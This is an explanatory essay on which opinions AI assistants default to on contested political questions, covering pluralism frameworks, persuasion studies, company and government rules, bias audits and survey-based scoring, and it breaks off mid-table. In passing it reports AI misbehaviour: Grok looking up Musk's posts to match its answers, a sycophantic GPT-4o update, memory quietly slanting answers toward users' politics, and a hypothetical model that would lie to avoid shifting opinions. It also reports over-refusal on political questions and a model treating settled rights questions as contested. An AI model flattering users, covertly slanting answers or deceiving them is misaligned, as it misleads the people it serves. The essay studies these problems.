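# Whose opinions an AI assistant should default to on contested questions

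## What a default position is and when a question is contested

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini political and moral questions. Suppose someone asks, "Should my country keep the death penalty or abolish it?" and gives no hint of their own view, and the operator (the business that runs the app) has given the assistant no instructions on the subject. The assistant must still reply, and that reply is its default position. Choosing a default becomes a problem on contested questions, which are public questions that people disagree about and that evidence alone does not settle.

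### Five answers to one question

An assistant asked about the death penalty could take a side and say, for example, that the state should abolish it. It could present the cases for keeping and ending it, report what share of the public holds each view, or decline to answer, perhaps saying that it has no political opinions. It could also mirror the user by inferring from earlier messages that they are probably conservative or progressive and answering to match.

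Taking a side has the most obvious effect, since everyone who asks hears the same recommendation. An assistant that sets out both sides can still favor one through the order and length of the arguments. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports how 18 language models, the programs that underlie assistants, described the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the presumptive candidates for US president, on 45 topics. On average, the models wrote 170 words about the good effects of Biden's policies and 147 about those of Trump's. They wrote 144 words about the bad effects of Biden's policies and 165 about those of Trump's. A user who asked for both the good and bad effects would have read a fuller case for Biden, even if every sentence was true.

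Declining to answer can lean in the same way. The models in that study refused 35.6% of the questions about the harms of Biden's policies but only 16.9% of those about the harms of Trump's. The 2023 essay *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports a small test with 62 political statements, on which GPT-4 declined to give an opinion 52 times and the older GPT-3.5 declined 33 times. When the testers forced a multiple-choice answer, both models responded directly about 80% of the time, so refusal depended heavily on how the question was asked. The essay favours declining as a default for a mainstream product, but it warns that a chatbot used by millions of people may narrow what they think is acceptable to say if it treats a subject as off limits. That risk exists even when refusals fall evenly on all sides, and it does not depend on the model, although the two tested are long out of date.

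Mirroring users' opinions spares them views they dislike but confirms the ones they already have. The essay describes this as a catch-22 for developers when users deliberately set their assistant to answer as a Republican or a Democrat. An assistant that mirrors by default also confirms the opinions of people who never asked for that. Reporting the share of people who hold each view in a poll avoids guesswork about the user, but it gives no reasons for either view, and someone has to choose the poll.

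*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains the problem with a default meant to have no effect on anyone's opinion. If a developer measured how far users' opinions shifted over many conversations and trained the model until the shift was zero, the training would penalise changes of mind made for good reasons as well as bad ones. The model would then hide strong arguments, or lie, to keep users' opinions from changing. Someone who supports executions because they believe executions deter murder, and who asks whether that is true, would get a vague answer when the evidence was most likely to change their mind.

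Stray also finds the instruction to "just present the facts" inadequate. A writer can mislead with only true statements, by leaving some out or by framing the rest, so the instruction gives little guidance until someone says which facts matter most. Stray's own proposal, an answer that opposing sides approve of equally, is another possible default, and it also involves choosing whom to satisfy.

### Whose opinions, and in what form

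To report poll shares, an assistant needs a survey of a particular group of people. The reference population is the group whose opinions an assistant is compared with or told to reflect, such as adults in the United States or everyone who uses the product. The reference distribution is the share of that population that gives each answer, as estimated by a survey. Suppose a survey on the death penalty finds that 55% would keep it, 40% would abolish it and 5% don't know. These shares would change if the reference population were another country or the whole world, and an assistant can't tell from the user's question which population is the right one.

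*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to turn a range of opinions into an answer. Researchers still use its terms. For example, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the field under the same headings.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. In the version of Sorensen and colleagues, the window W(x) for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers to it, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic when its output covers the whole set:

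M(x) = W(x)

A single reply on the death penalty would have to include the argument that murderers deserve to die, the argument that executions deter crime, the risk of executing innocent people, and the view that no state may kill its prisoners. It would probably also need some intermediate positions, such as keeping the penalty only for mass murder. An answer that only lists points for and against can therefore be incomplete.

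Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping their answers by meaning, polling again on which answers are reasonable, and dropping any that fall below a minimum level of support. A badly drawn window produces false balance, where a weak view appears as the equal of a strong one. They also suggest that the reply could state how much support each view has, though they note that models of the time struggled to do so. One earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge the results, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler method that trains one small model to write answers that cover the window directly.

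Distributional pluralism works on frequencies. A model has this property, with respect to a reference population G, when it is as likely to give an answer as G is:

P(M gives answer y to question x) = share of G that gives answer y to x

If a hundred people asked a distributionally pluralist assistant about the death penalty, then on the invented figures about 55 would hear "keep it", 40 would hear "abolish it" and five would hear that the assistant doesn't know. Each user would get a single answer, chosen at random in proportion to how common it is. A report of the poll would instead give everyone all three figures, and an assistant that always gave the majority's answer would tell everyone "keep it". Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, for instance to try out a questionnaire before paying for real respondents. They point out that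 a common opinion will come up often even if it is harmful, and that many open-ended questions have no frequency data. Whether a match with public opinion could justify an answer is a separate question.

Under steerable pluralism, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, such as a philosophy, a political outlook or a culture, and must give a reply that follows faithfully from a. For example, it argues against executions from the sanctity of life when told to answer as a Catholic who opposes them, and argues for them just as well when told to answer as a campaigner for victims' families who supports them. This ability is useful, but it doesn't settle what the model should do by default, when nobody has supplied an a. Mirroring guesses the missing attribute. *Reflections and New Directions* counts personalisation to a user's values as a form of steerable pluralism, and Sorensen and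 colleagues warn that broad attributes can flatten people into stereotypes. That danger is surely greater when the attribute is inferred from a few messages.

### Three tests of whether a question is open

None of this is needed for a question with a known answer, so someone has to sort the open questions from the settled ones. Schoolteachers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because they must decide which questions to teach as open and which as settled. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy trace the debate in their book *The Political Classroom*. Philosophers of education have worked with three main tests for whether a question is open.

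The simplest test of whether a question is contested is whether people disagree about it. The epistemic criterion, which the philosopher Michael Hand defends, counts a question as contested only if contrary views on it are both reasonable. The political criterion counts a question as contested when the public values of a democratic society, such as equal rights for citizens, do not already settle it. These tests can classify the same question differently.

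| Question | People in fact disagree | Contrary views are both reasonable | Public values do not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do humans cause global warming? | Open | Settled | Open, if the test covers factual questions |
| Should there be a carbon tax? | Open | Open | Open |
| Is the earth flat? | Open only if a tiny minority is enough | Settled | Open, if the test covers factual questions |

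The carbon tax is an easy example of a contested question. People can accept all the evidence on how much a tax would cut emissions and what it would cost households, and still disagree about how to weigh present costs against later harm. The public may want people protected from a changing climate without preferring a tax to regulation.

Whether humans cause global warming is an open question if judged by public disagreement, since plenty of people deny it, but a settled one if judged by the evidence. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes between experts and a significant part of the public from disputes among experts alone. Warming fits the first category. Such disputes are persistent and emotional and concern matters of public importance, which explains why warming feels like an open question even though specialists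 do not treat it as one.

Both of the other tests can wrongly treat the shape of the earth as a contested question. If any disagreement is enough, a handful of people can make any question contested, including whether the Holocaust happened. The political criterion, read literally, also leaves the earth's shape open, because equal rights have no bearing on it. Its defenders can apply it only to moral and political questions and use scientific evidence to settle factual ones. Community agreement would then justify teaching that slavery is wrong, and scientific evidence would justify teaching that humans are warming the climate.

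Hand rejects the division and wants one standard, the epistemic criterion, for both kinds of question. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) defends the criterion for what Tillson calls "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's key arguments for it. *Revisited* (Hand, 2025) surveys the objections made since 2008 and answers one that Hand names the "value worry". The practical difficulty for an assistant is that somebody must judge which views are reasonable, and on moral questions people often disagree about that too.

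Hess and McAvoy prefer a narrower form of the disagreement test. They consider a question open when it is part of active political debate, whether on ballots, in courts, in party platforms, in legislatures or in the demands of a movement. This excludes the question of whether the earth is flat without any appeal to philosophy. Global warming could still count as open wherever a party disputes the science, but Hess and McAvoy also separate empirical questions, which evidence can answer, from policy questions, which evidence alone cannot settle. The same distinction helps with the death penalty. Whether executions deter murder is an empirical question, so an assistant can report the evidence on it while leaving the policy question open.

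These differences also affect how assistants are designed. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Read literally, this definition puts denial of human-caused warming inside the Overton window wherever enough people believe it, even though the opposite answer meets their definition of a correct one because evidence can conclusively verify it. They allow developers to impose further top-down restrictions, and a developer would need one to exclude this denial.

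A better test counts a question as contested only when people disagree about it and evidence cannot settle it. This test excludes global warming and the flat earth because evidence settles them. It also excludes the wrongness of slavery because almost nobody disputes it, even though no measurement could prove it. The carbon tax and the death penalty still count as contested.

The remaining question is how many people must hold a view before an assistant should include it. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps those with consequences for many people, and compares the problem to the one Wikipedia's editors face when they exclude "fringe" views. On whether an assistant should give both sides of the flat-earth debate, he answers "Perhaps", but adds that it would be tiresome to hedge such a well-supported fact every time it came up. Whether a question is contested can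 also depend on the country. In a country whose constitution forbids executions as a violation of human dignity, public values have arguably settled the question of the death penalty, but they may not have in a neighboring country that the same assistant serves.

### How far an assistant can shift opinion

A default in a popular assistant reaches everyone who asks, while a newspaper's slant reaches only its own readers, who can buy a different paper. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* points out that a small number of developers set policies that affect billions of people. How much this matters depends on whether conversations with an assistant change anyone's mind.

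Potter and colleagues tested this during the 2024 US presidential campaign, while Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate. They asked 935 registered voters to divide 100 points between Biden and Trump. Then 695 of them had a five-exchange conversation with one of three models, each instructed to discuss the candidates' policies, with no instruction to persuade. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political topics. Among those who talked to a model, average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among neutral voters, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Compared with the writing group, talking to a model raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

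The study's best-known figure is a larger shift, with Biden's lead in the sample growing from 0.7% to 4.6%. But that calculation counts anyone above 50 points as a full vote for Biden, so a neutral voter who moves from 50 to 55 adds as much to the lead as one who moves to 100. The researchers measured the change straight after the conversation, and they could not tell which feature of it had moved people. Stray reports that the models were instructed to include their "own subjective thoughts". If so, the experiment comes closer to testing an assistant that takes sides than one that doesn't share its views.

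Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the position the researchers had measured for that model. The study also compared 43 models with legislators, judges and ordinary voters. The models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on some topics cancelled out opposing ones on others. A model's centrist average therefore doesn't show what it will tell someone about a particular issue, such as the death penalty.

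The most recent experiment is reassuring, at least about hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

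Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which put people into persuasive conversations they might never have sought, probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for covert nudging, though how much nudging users received depended on how often they raised the subject. Large effects also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after an AI or a human had tried to persuade them. The AI's effect on attitudes was still detectable, but only about 14% of it remained.

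These numbers are not directly comparable. Potter and colleagues measured support for a candidate after a chat with no persuasive aim, Aldahoul and Ibrahim measured movement toward a model's own position on an issue, and Velez and colleagues measured deliberate persuasion, hidden or open. Someone who asks an assistant about the death penalty is in a situation between these. Unlike the users in the covert condition, they raised the subject and are paying attention to the reply, but the assistant has not been told to persuade them. The shifts of roughly two to four points in the two studies without a persuasive aim are probably the nearest guide, though both studies used assistants that leaned one way. None of these experiments compared the effects of a two-sided answer, a poll result and a refusal on different groups asking the same question, and choosing a default would require that comparison.

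## The rules companies and governments have set

Developers have chosen defaults without that comparison, and most have now published them. The usual default on a contested question is to describe several views and endorse none. Developers differ on which questions count as contested and on who may change the default. Governments have also begun to set rules, and in China the state dictates the answers to some questions.

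### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the most detailed rules, called the Model Spec. The company announced the latest revision, dated October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, operators direct their own apps within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the operator.

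Objectivity is still the default in OpenAI's Model Spec. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and operators can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but that the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user prefers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged.

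OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version that this revision replaced, gives examples of when the model should take a stance. On factual questions, such as whether the earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental violations of human rights, it should take a stance, so a user who asks whether slavery should be legal should be told that slavery is wrong.

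The death penalty is hard to place in these categories because its standing differs from country to country. OpenAI gives genocide and slavery as examples of clear violations, so a model would probably handle the death penalty as it handles euthanasia.

OpenAI also told the model to present the strongest arguments for every significant position and divide its attention according to each position's "level of acceptance and evidential support". The rule therefore depends partly on public opinion, but OpenAI named no reference population or survey, so the model has to judge how widely people accept a view. OpenAI has separately compared how people rank sample answers with how a model applying the Spec ranks them. This checks the rules against people's preferences but does not measure public opinion on issues such as the death penalty.

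In its 2025 rules, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence favors the status quo. Users could still ask for an argument for one side, such as the case for capping city buildings at three stories. Operators could change the default. In one example, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it answers "No". OpenAI acknowledged that this user may not know about the change. It was stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside customization must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

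### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two companies want much the same behavior on politics. Anthropic compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people on every side and keep their personal opinions out of the job. By default, Claude should give balanced information in neutral language and not volunteer political opinions. It may politely decline if a user asks for its opinion. Operators can change this default, for instance for a debate-practice app that argues one side.

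Anthropic applies this reticence where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it. Together, these rules come close to requiring both disagreement and inconclusive evidence before Claude holds back.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested its own and rival models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The two requests in each pair approached the same subject from opposite political sides, and an AI grader checked whether the model had helped both equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These models are all old now. The score measures symmetry, so a model that wrote two equally good one-sided essays could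 score well and still lean when a user states no view.

Google has said publicly that its Gemini app should follow users' directions and express its own opinions only when users ask for them. Google has also relied on refusal more openly than its rivals. During the 2024 elections, it stopped Gemini from answering questions about candidates and sent people to its search engine instead.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides. It also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous version.

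xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, puts more weight on reaching the truth than on balance. In July 2025 its standing instructions told its model, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. That month, users noticed something odd about the newly released Grok 4. When they asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before it replied. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behavior and found no instruction telling Grok to consult Musk. TechCrunch saw similar searches when it asked about immigration and abortion.

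xAI's explanation was that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked up what the company or Musk thought so that it could match them. The company changed the instructions to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. Nobody had given the model a viewpoint, and it had settled on a reference population of one man. The other companies' rules don't name a reference population either, and none of the five ties its default to an opinion survey.

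### What governments require

The US federal government has mainly tried to influence AI models through its own purchasing. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It does not restrict what companies sell to other customers. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of a dogma that models should not favor, so its account of neutrality is based on one side's complaint. That complaint had some basis, since American raters of both parties perceived a left-leaning slant in most companies' models that year.

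In December 2025, the government issued guidance on how agencies should apply the order. The political economist Andrew Hall quotes its central exception in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*: developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user has prompted them or can readily see them. The government therefore accepts a slanted answer if the slant is open, but an operator's hidden instruction to oppose affirmative action, which OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed, would be hard to reconcile with that condition in a federal contract. Neither the order nor the guidance uses a survey to define the neutral answer.

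China regulates what AI services can say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. In 2024, a standards committee turned these rules into a test. Each provider keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider keeps another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that refused all political questions would fail.

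These rules can prevent an assistant from treating a question as open even when the public disagrees about it. OpenAI used one such question, about the story of Tiananmen Square, to illustrate the opposite policy. In its example, a good answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and notes that China still censors discussion of them. An answer that changes the subject or describes the square only as a famous landmark violates the policy.

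### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, offer a way to compare these rules. They argue that no assistant can be completely neutral, because a moderate view is still political and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Even a model that is balanced on average may lean in a particular reply, because its replies vary at random. They propose eight approximations of neutrality. Four apply to single replies, three to an assistant's behavior as a whole, and one to the whole market.

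| Approximation | How it works | Main cost | Closest rule or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users get no help, and some may miss information they need | Google's limits on election questions in 2024 |
| Avoidance | It gives related information but no direct answer | The reply can confuse users, or seem to endorse the facts it mentions | OpenAI's 2025 rules reject it |
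| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Replies get long, and weak views can look as strong as good ones | Defaults at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted reply and labels the slant | The slant can still influence readers | The US exception for slant that users can see |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't tailor its replies | OpenAI's rule against guessing a user's views |
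| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It reinforces what users already believe | No company's stated default |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the assistant's leanings and their sources | Disclosure doesn't remove the leanings | Partly met when OpenAI and xAI publish their instructions |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers and not know which assistant leans which way | No single company can provide it |

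xAI's rule fits none of these neatly, because a model that looks for the true answer may take a side without labeling it as one. China's rules don't approximate neutrality at all on the questions that the state has closed.

Fisher and colleagues score each approximation on five qualities: utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over the information they get. None has all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, lacking only user agency. Refusal is safe, clear and fair but lacks utility and user agency. Reasonable pluralism lacks safety and clarity, since a long reply that includes every view may include harmful ones and make the point hard to find.

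Two of the approximations directly conflict. Let M(x|K) be the model's reply to question x when it has information K about the user. Uniform neutrality requires that

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

for different sets of user information K and L. A Democrat and a Republican who ask about the death penalty should get roughly the same reply. Under reflective neutrality, each user gets a version of the model with that user's own leanings, so the replies should differ. Uniform neutrality doesn't guarantee balance either. A model that praised Trump and Obama equally warmly would pass, although it took a side in both replies.

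The researchers also checked which approximations models used in early 2025. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 gave one-sided answers to 20.8% of them without saying they were one-sided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives on 68.8% of questions about rights in the UN's declaration, which the researchers thought deserved direct answers. GPT-4o labeled the replies, including its own, and people who checked a small sample agreed with its labels 75% of the time. All of the models are now out of date, but Claude's results show that a model can also fail by treating too many questions as contested.

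### What audits have measured

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a much larger test by the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, with Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 people in the United States rated the slant of the replies. On 18 of the questions, raters saw nearly all the replies as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. xAI's models had the second strongest, despite the company's promise of unbiased output.

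One question was whether to abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that the United States should abolish it because human life is always valuable. The reply didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and raters saw it as left-leaning. The researchers then told models to be neutral. Given this instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Raters trusted neutral replies like this more and rated them as better. A short instruction can change the perceived slant a good deal.

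*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used the Swedish election of September 2026 to test six models on writing tasks. It combined 107 issues, mostly from Swedish online voter guides, with 77 tasks such as writing a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. Each request came in three versions, one favorable to the proposal, one unfavorable and one neutral. The models produced 148,302 responses, and an AI classifier sorted the usable ones by how far each supported or opposed the proposal.

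Only the neutral requests test a model's defaults. For each model, the table shows the number of issues, out of 107, on which at least half of its texts were balanced, and the number on which at least half presented only the case in favor.

| Model | Mostly balanced texts | Mostly one-sided texts in favor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 issues | 2 issues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
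| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

GPT comes closest to OpenAI's stated default. But a text in favor of a proposal is not necessarily left-wing or right-wing, since the proposals ranged from a wealth tax to faster deportations. The neutral requests may also have led the models toward support. The researchers' example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which encourages an argument in favor. This may partly explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue.

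To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues gave every text a score from +2 (only arguments in favor) to −2 (only arguments against) and averaged them by issue. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its score was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

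while the other models averaged +0.83. Grok was also well to the right of them on whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, with a score of +1.22 against an average of −0.03.

The researchers then measured the average gap between each model's scores and each party's positions on 97 issues. The Social Democrats, a center-left party, were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Grok was practically as close to the center-right Moderates. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is therefore justified in reporting no clear party preference. The evidence for its middle-ground claim is weaker, because parties could only score −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on every issue and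 be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's ideology. The researchers had also not finished checking the AI classifier against human judgment.

### Why the audits disagree

OpenAI's models look the most slanted to American raters but the most balanced in the Swedish test. Grok seems left-leaning in the American test, conservative on several issues in the Swedish one, and almost perfectly even-handed in Anthropic's. Some of this reflects change over time, since the American study tested models available by early 2025 and the Swedish one tested models from the summer of 2026. xAI had reason to change Grok. Chalmers University of Technology quotes Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, as saying that Musk has said he wants the model closer to his own views and that she sees more of those views in its texts.

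The tests also measure different things. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured how slanted replies look to Americans, who judge them by their own idea of the center. Bruinsma and colleagues compared replies with the positions of Swedish parties, Anthropic compared them with the model's own reply to the opposite request, and OpinionQA compares them with US polls. OpenAI's models could do well on one of these tests and badly on another even if their replies stayed the same.

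Hall concedes that what raters perceive as neutral may be wrong on the facts, and Harrison quotes his warning that neutrality is "not a panacea". In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), including Hall, object to using opinion polls and non-expert ratings as standards for judging news answers. They had journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals write editorial standards for neutrality, then trained AI judges to apply them. This gives the decision to people with more experience, but somebody still has to choose them. The researchers try to reduce that problem by including people with a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds on each panel.

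The form of the question also matters, because a direct question about the death penalty invites a verdict while a request for a speech invites advocacy. In the Swedish study, models explicitly instructed to oppose a proposal did so at least 97% of the time. Averages can also hide differences on particular issues. In Aldahoul and Ibrahim's study, Grok's overall distance from the parties was unremarkable, but it differed sharply from other models on migration and gender.

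The Swedish and American tests share one limit: both sent questions to models that knew nothing about the person asking.

### Defaults that shift with the user

ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations when it answers a new question, so two people who ask about the same election may get different replies. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked the same questions in each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's wording varies from one answer to the next, so the two answers without memory showed how much replies differ by chance.

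Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3, favoring the Democratic side, to +3, favoring the Republican side. They were not told which answers had used memory. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance variation, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party.

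Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright endorsement. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. These results are preliminary, and the effect is small. But CITP notes that, even with memory off, models can often see a user's full name and approximate location. If those details also affect the answers, the comparison understates how much ChatGPT adapts to its users.

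OpenAI's rules were supposed to prevent this. Under the 2025 version, the model could depart from the objective default only if explicitly instructed to, and the October 2026 revision kept the rule against guessing. The audit began two days after that revision, and 林 reports that OpenAI said its models did not yet fully follow the new text. Parts of the revision may also conflict. Mowshowitz describes several new pages that instruct the model to use a person's history and, where possible, to do so silently or naturally. A model following those instructions might stress petrol prices to someone who often complains about them, which could favor one party even if the model never guessed how the person votes.

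There is a reasonable case for adapting to the user, because a reply that addresses what a person cares about is more useful to them, and a single national default can feel like somebody else's politics. Fisher and colleagues count utility and user agency as strengths of reflective neutrality. One question in the audit came from a voter who cares most about the cost of living and wants to know whom to support for the Senate in Texas. An answer that ignored that priority would be evasive. Some of the slant the judges detected may have come from addressing such priorities, since the issues people raise with a chatbot correlate with their politics.

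The case against adapting answers to a user's politics is mostly about doing it in secret. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* gives the example of someone whose history suggests they care strongly about transgender inclusion and who asks whether to restrict gender-affirming care for minors. The model could make the best case against restrictions and leave out the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted. The user would never learn that another person had received a different answer. Hall also points to April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to agree with people. In his research with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats liked left-leaning answers more than Republicans did, and Republicans liked right-leaning answers more than Democrats did, but both groups liked neutral answers best.

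Hall's remedy is to let users choose a slant openly. An assistant could give a neutral answer and then offer a conservative or libertarian reading, for example. It could also show two perspectives side by side, or let people pick a persona before they start. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, admits that menus would annoy people, that few might use them, and that somebody has to write the personas without caricature. A person who picks a conservative persona once and forgets it could also end up in the same echo chamber as before.

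Still, an open choice has a clear advantage over a silent one, because the user knows to discount the answer. It also fits the US guidance better. Hall reads the guidance as encouraging models to infer what users want, but the sentence he quotes permits ideological judgments only if users prompted them or can readily see them. A slant inferred from old conversations may not meet either condition.

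It is harder to judge whether silent adaptation does harm than whether it breaks the rules. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, covert arguments against people's views barely changed those views. ChatGPT's memory instead pushes people toward views they already hold, and neither that experiment nor the Princeton audit measured whether this hardens those views. Until someone does, a sensible default is to use memory for facts about a person's situation, such as the state they vote in or a priority they have named, but not for their presumed politics. Developers could check whether presumed politics still affects answers as the Princeton researchers did, by asking the same question with memory on and off and comparing what each answer emphasizes.

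## How an assistant's answers are compared with the public's

The Princeton researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with one another. Comparing them with the public's also requires a survey and a way to measure how far apart two sets of answers are. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set out what has become the standard method. They built a collection of survey questions called OpinionQA and an opinion alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model's answers get closer to a population's.

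### From a survey question to a score

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of respondents who gave each answer, using Pew's weights to correct for an uneven sample. They did this for the public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over.

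To compare a model with the public, the researchers needed the model's equivalent of the share of people who chose each answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The researchers showed the model a question with its options labeled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probabilities of those letters. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. If a model gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, they treated it like a public that splits 60 to 40.

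They then measured the Wasserstein distance (WD) between the two sets of shares. This is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other, where movement is the share of answers moved times the number of steps, and the options are evenly spaced. Moving 10% of the answers one step, from "strongly favor" to "somewhat favor", gives a distance of 0.1, while moving them three steps, to "strongly oppose", gives 0.3. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both errors the same score.

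With N options, the distance can't exceed N − 1, which happens when one side always picks the first option and the other always picks the last. The score for a question is therefore

score = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

and a model's overall score is the average across all the questions.

### Why random answers can score well

Suppose a survey asks about the death penalty, offers four answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and finds the public split 40/30/20/10. To match a model that always answers "somewhat favor", 40% of the public would have to move one step, another 20% one step, and the last 10% two steps. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. The table compares this model with some others.

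| How the model answers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10, exactly like the public | 0 | 1 |
| At random, 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "somewhat favor" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "strongly favor" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "strongly oppose" | 2.0 | 0.33 |

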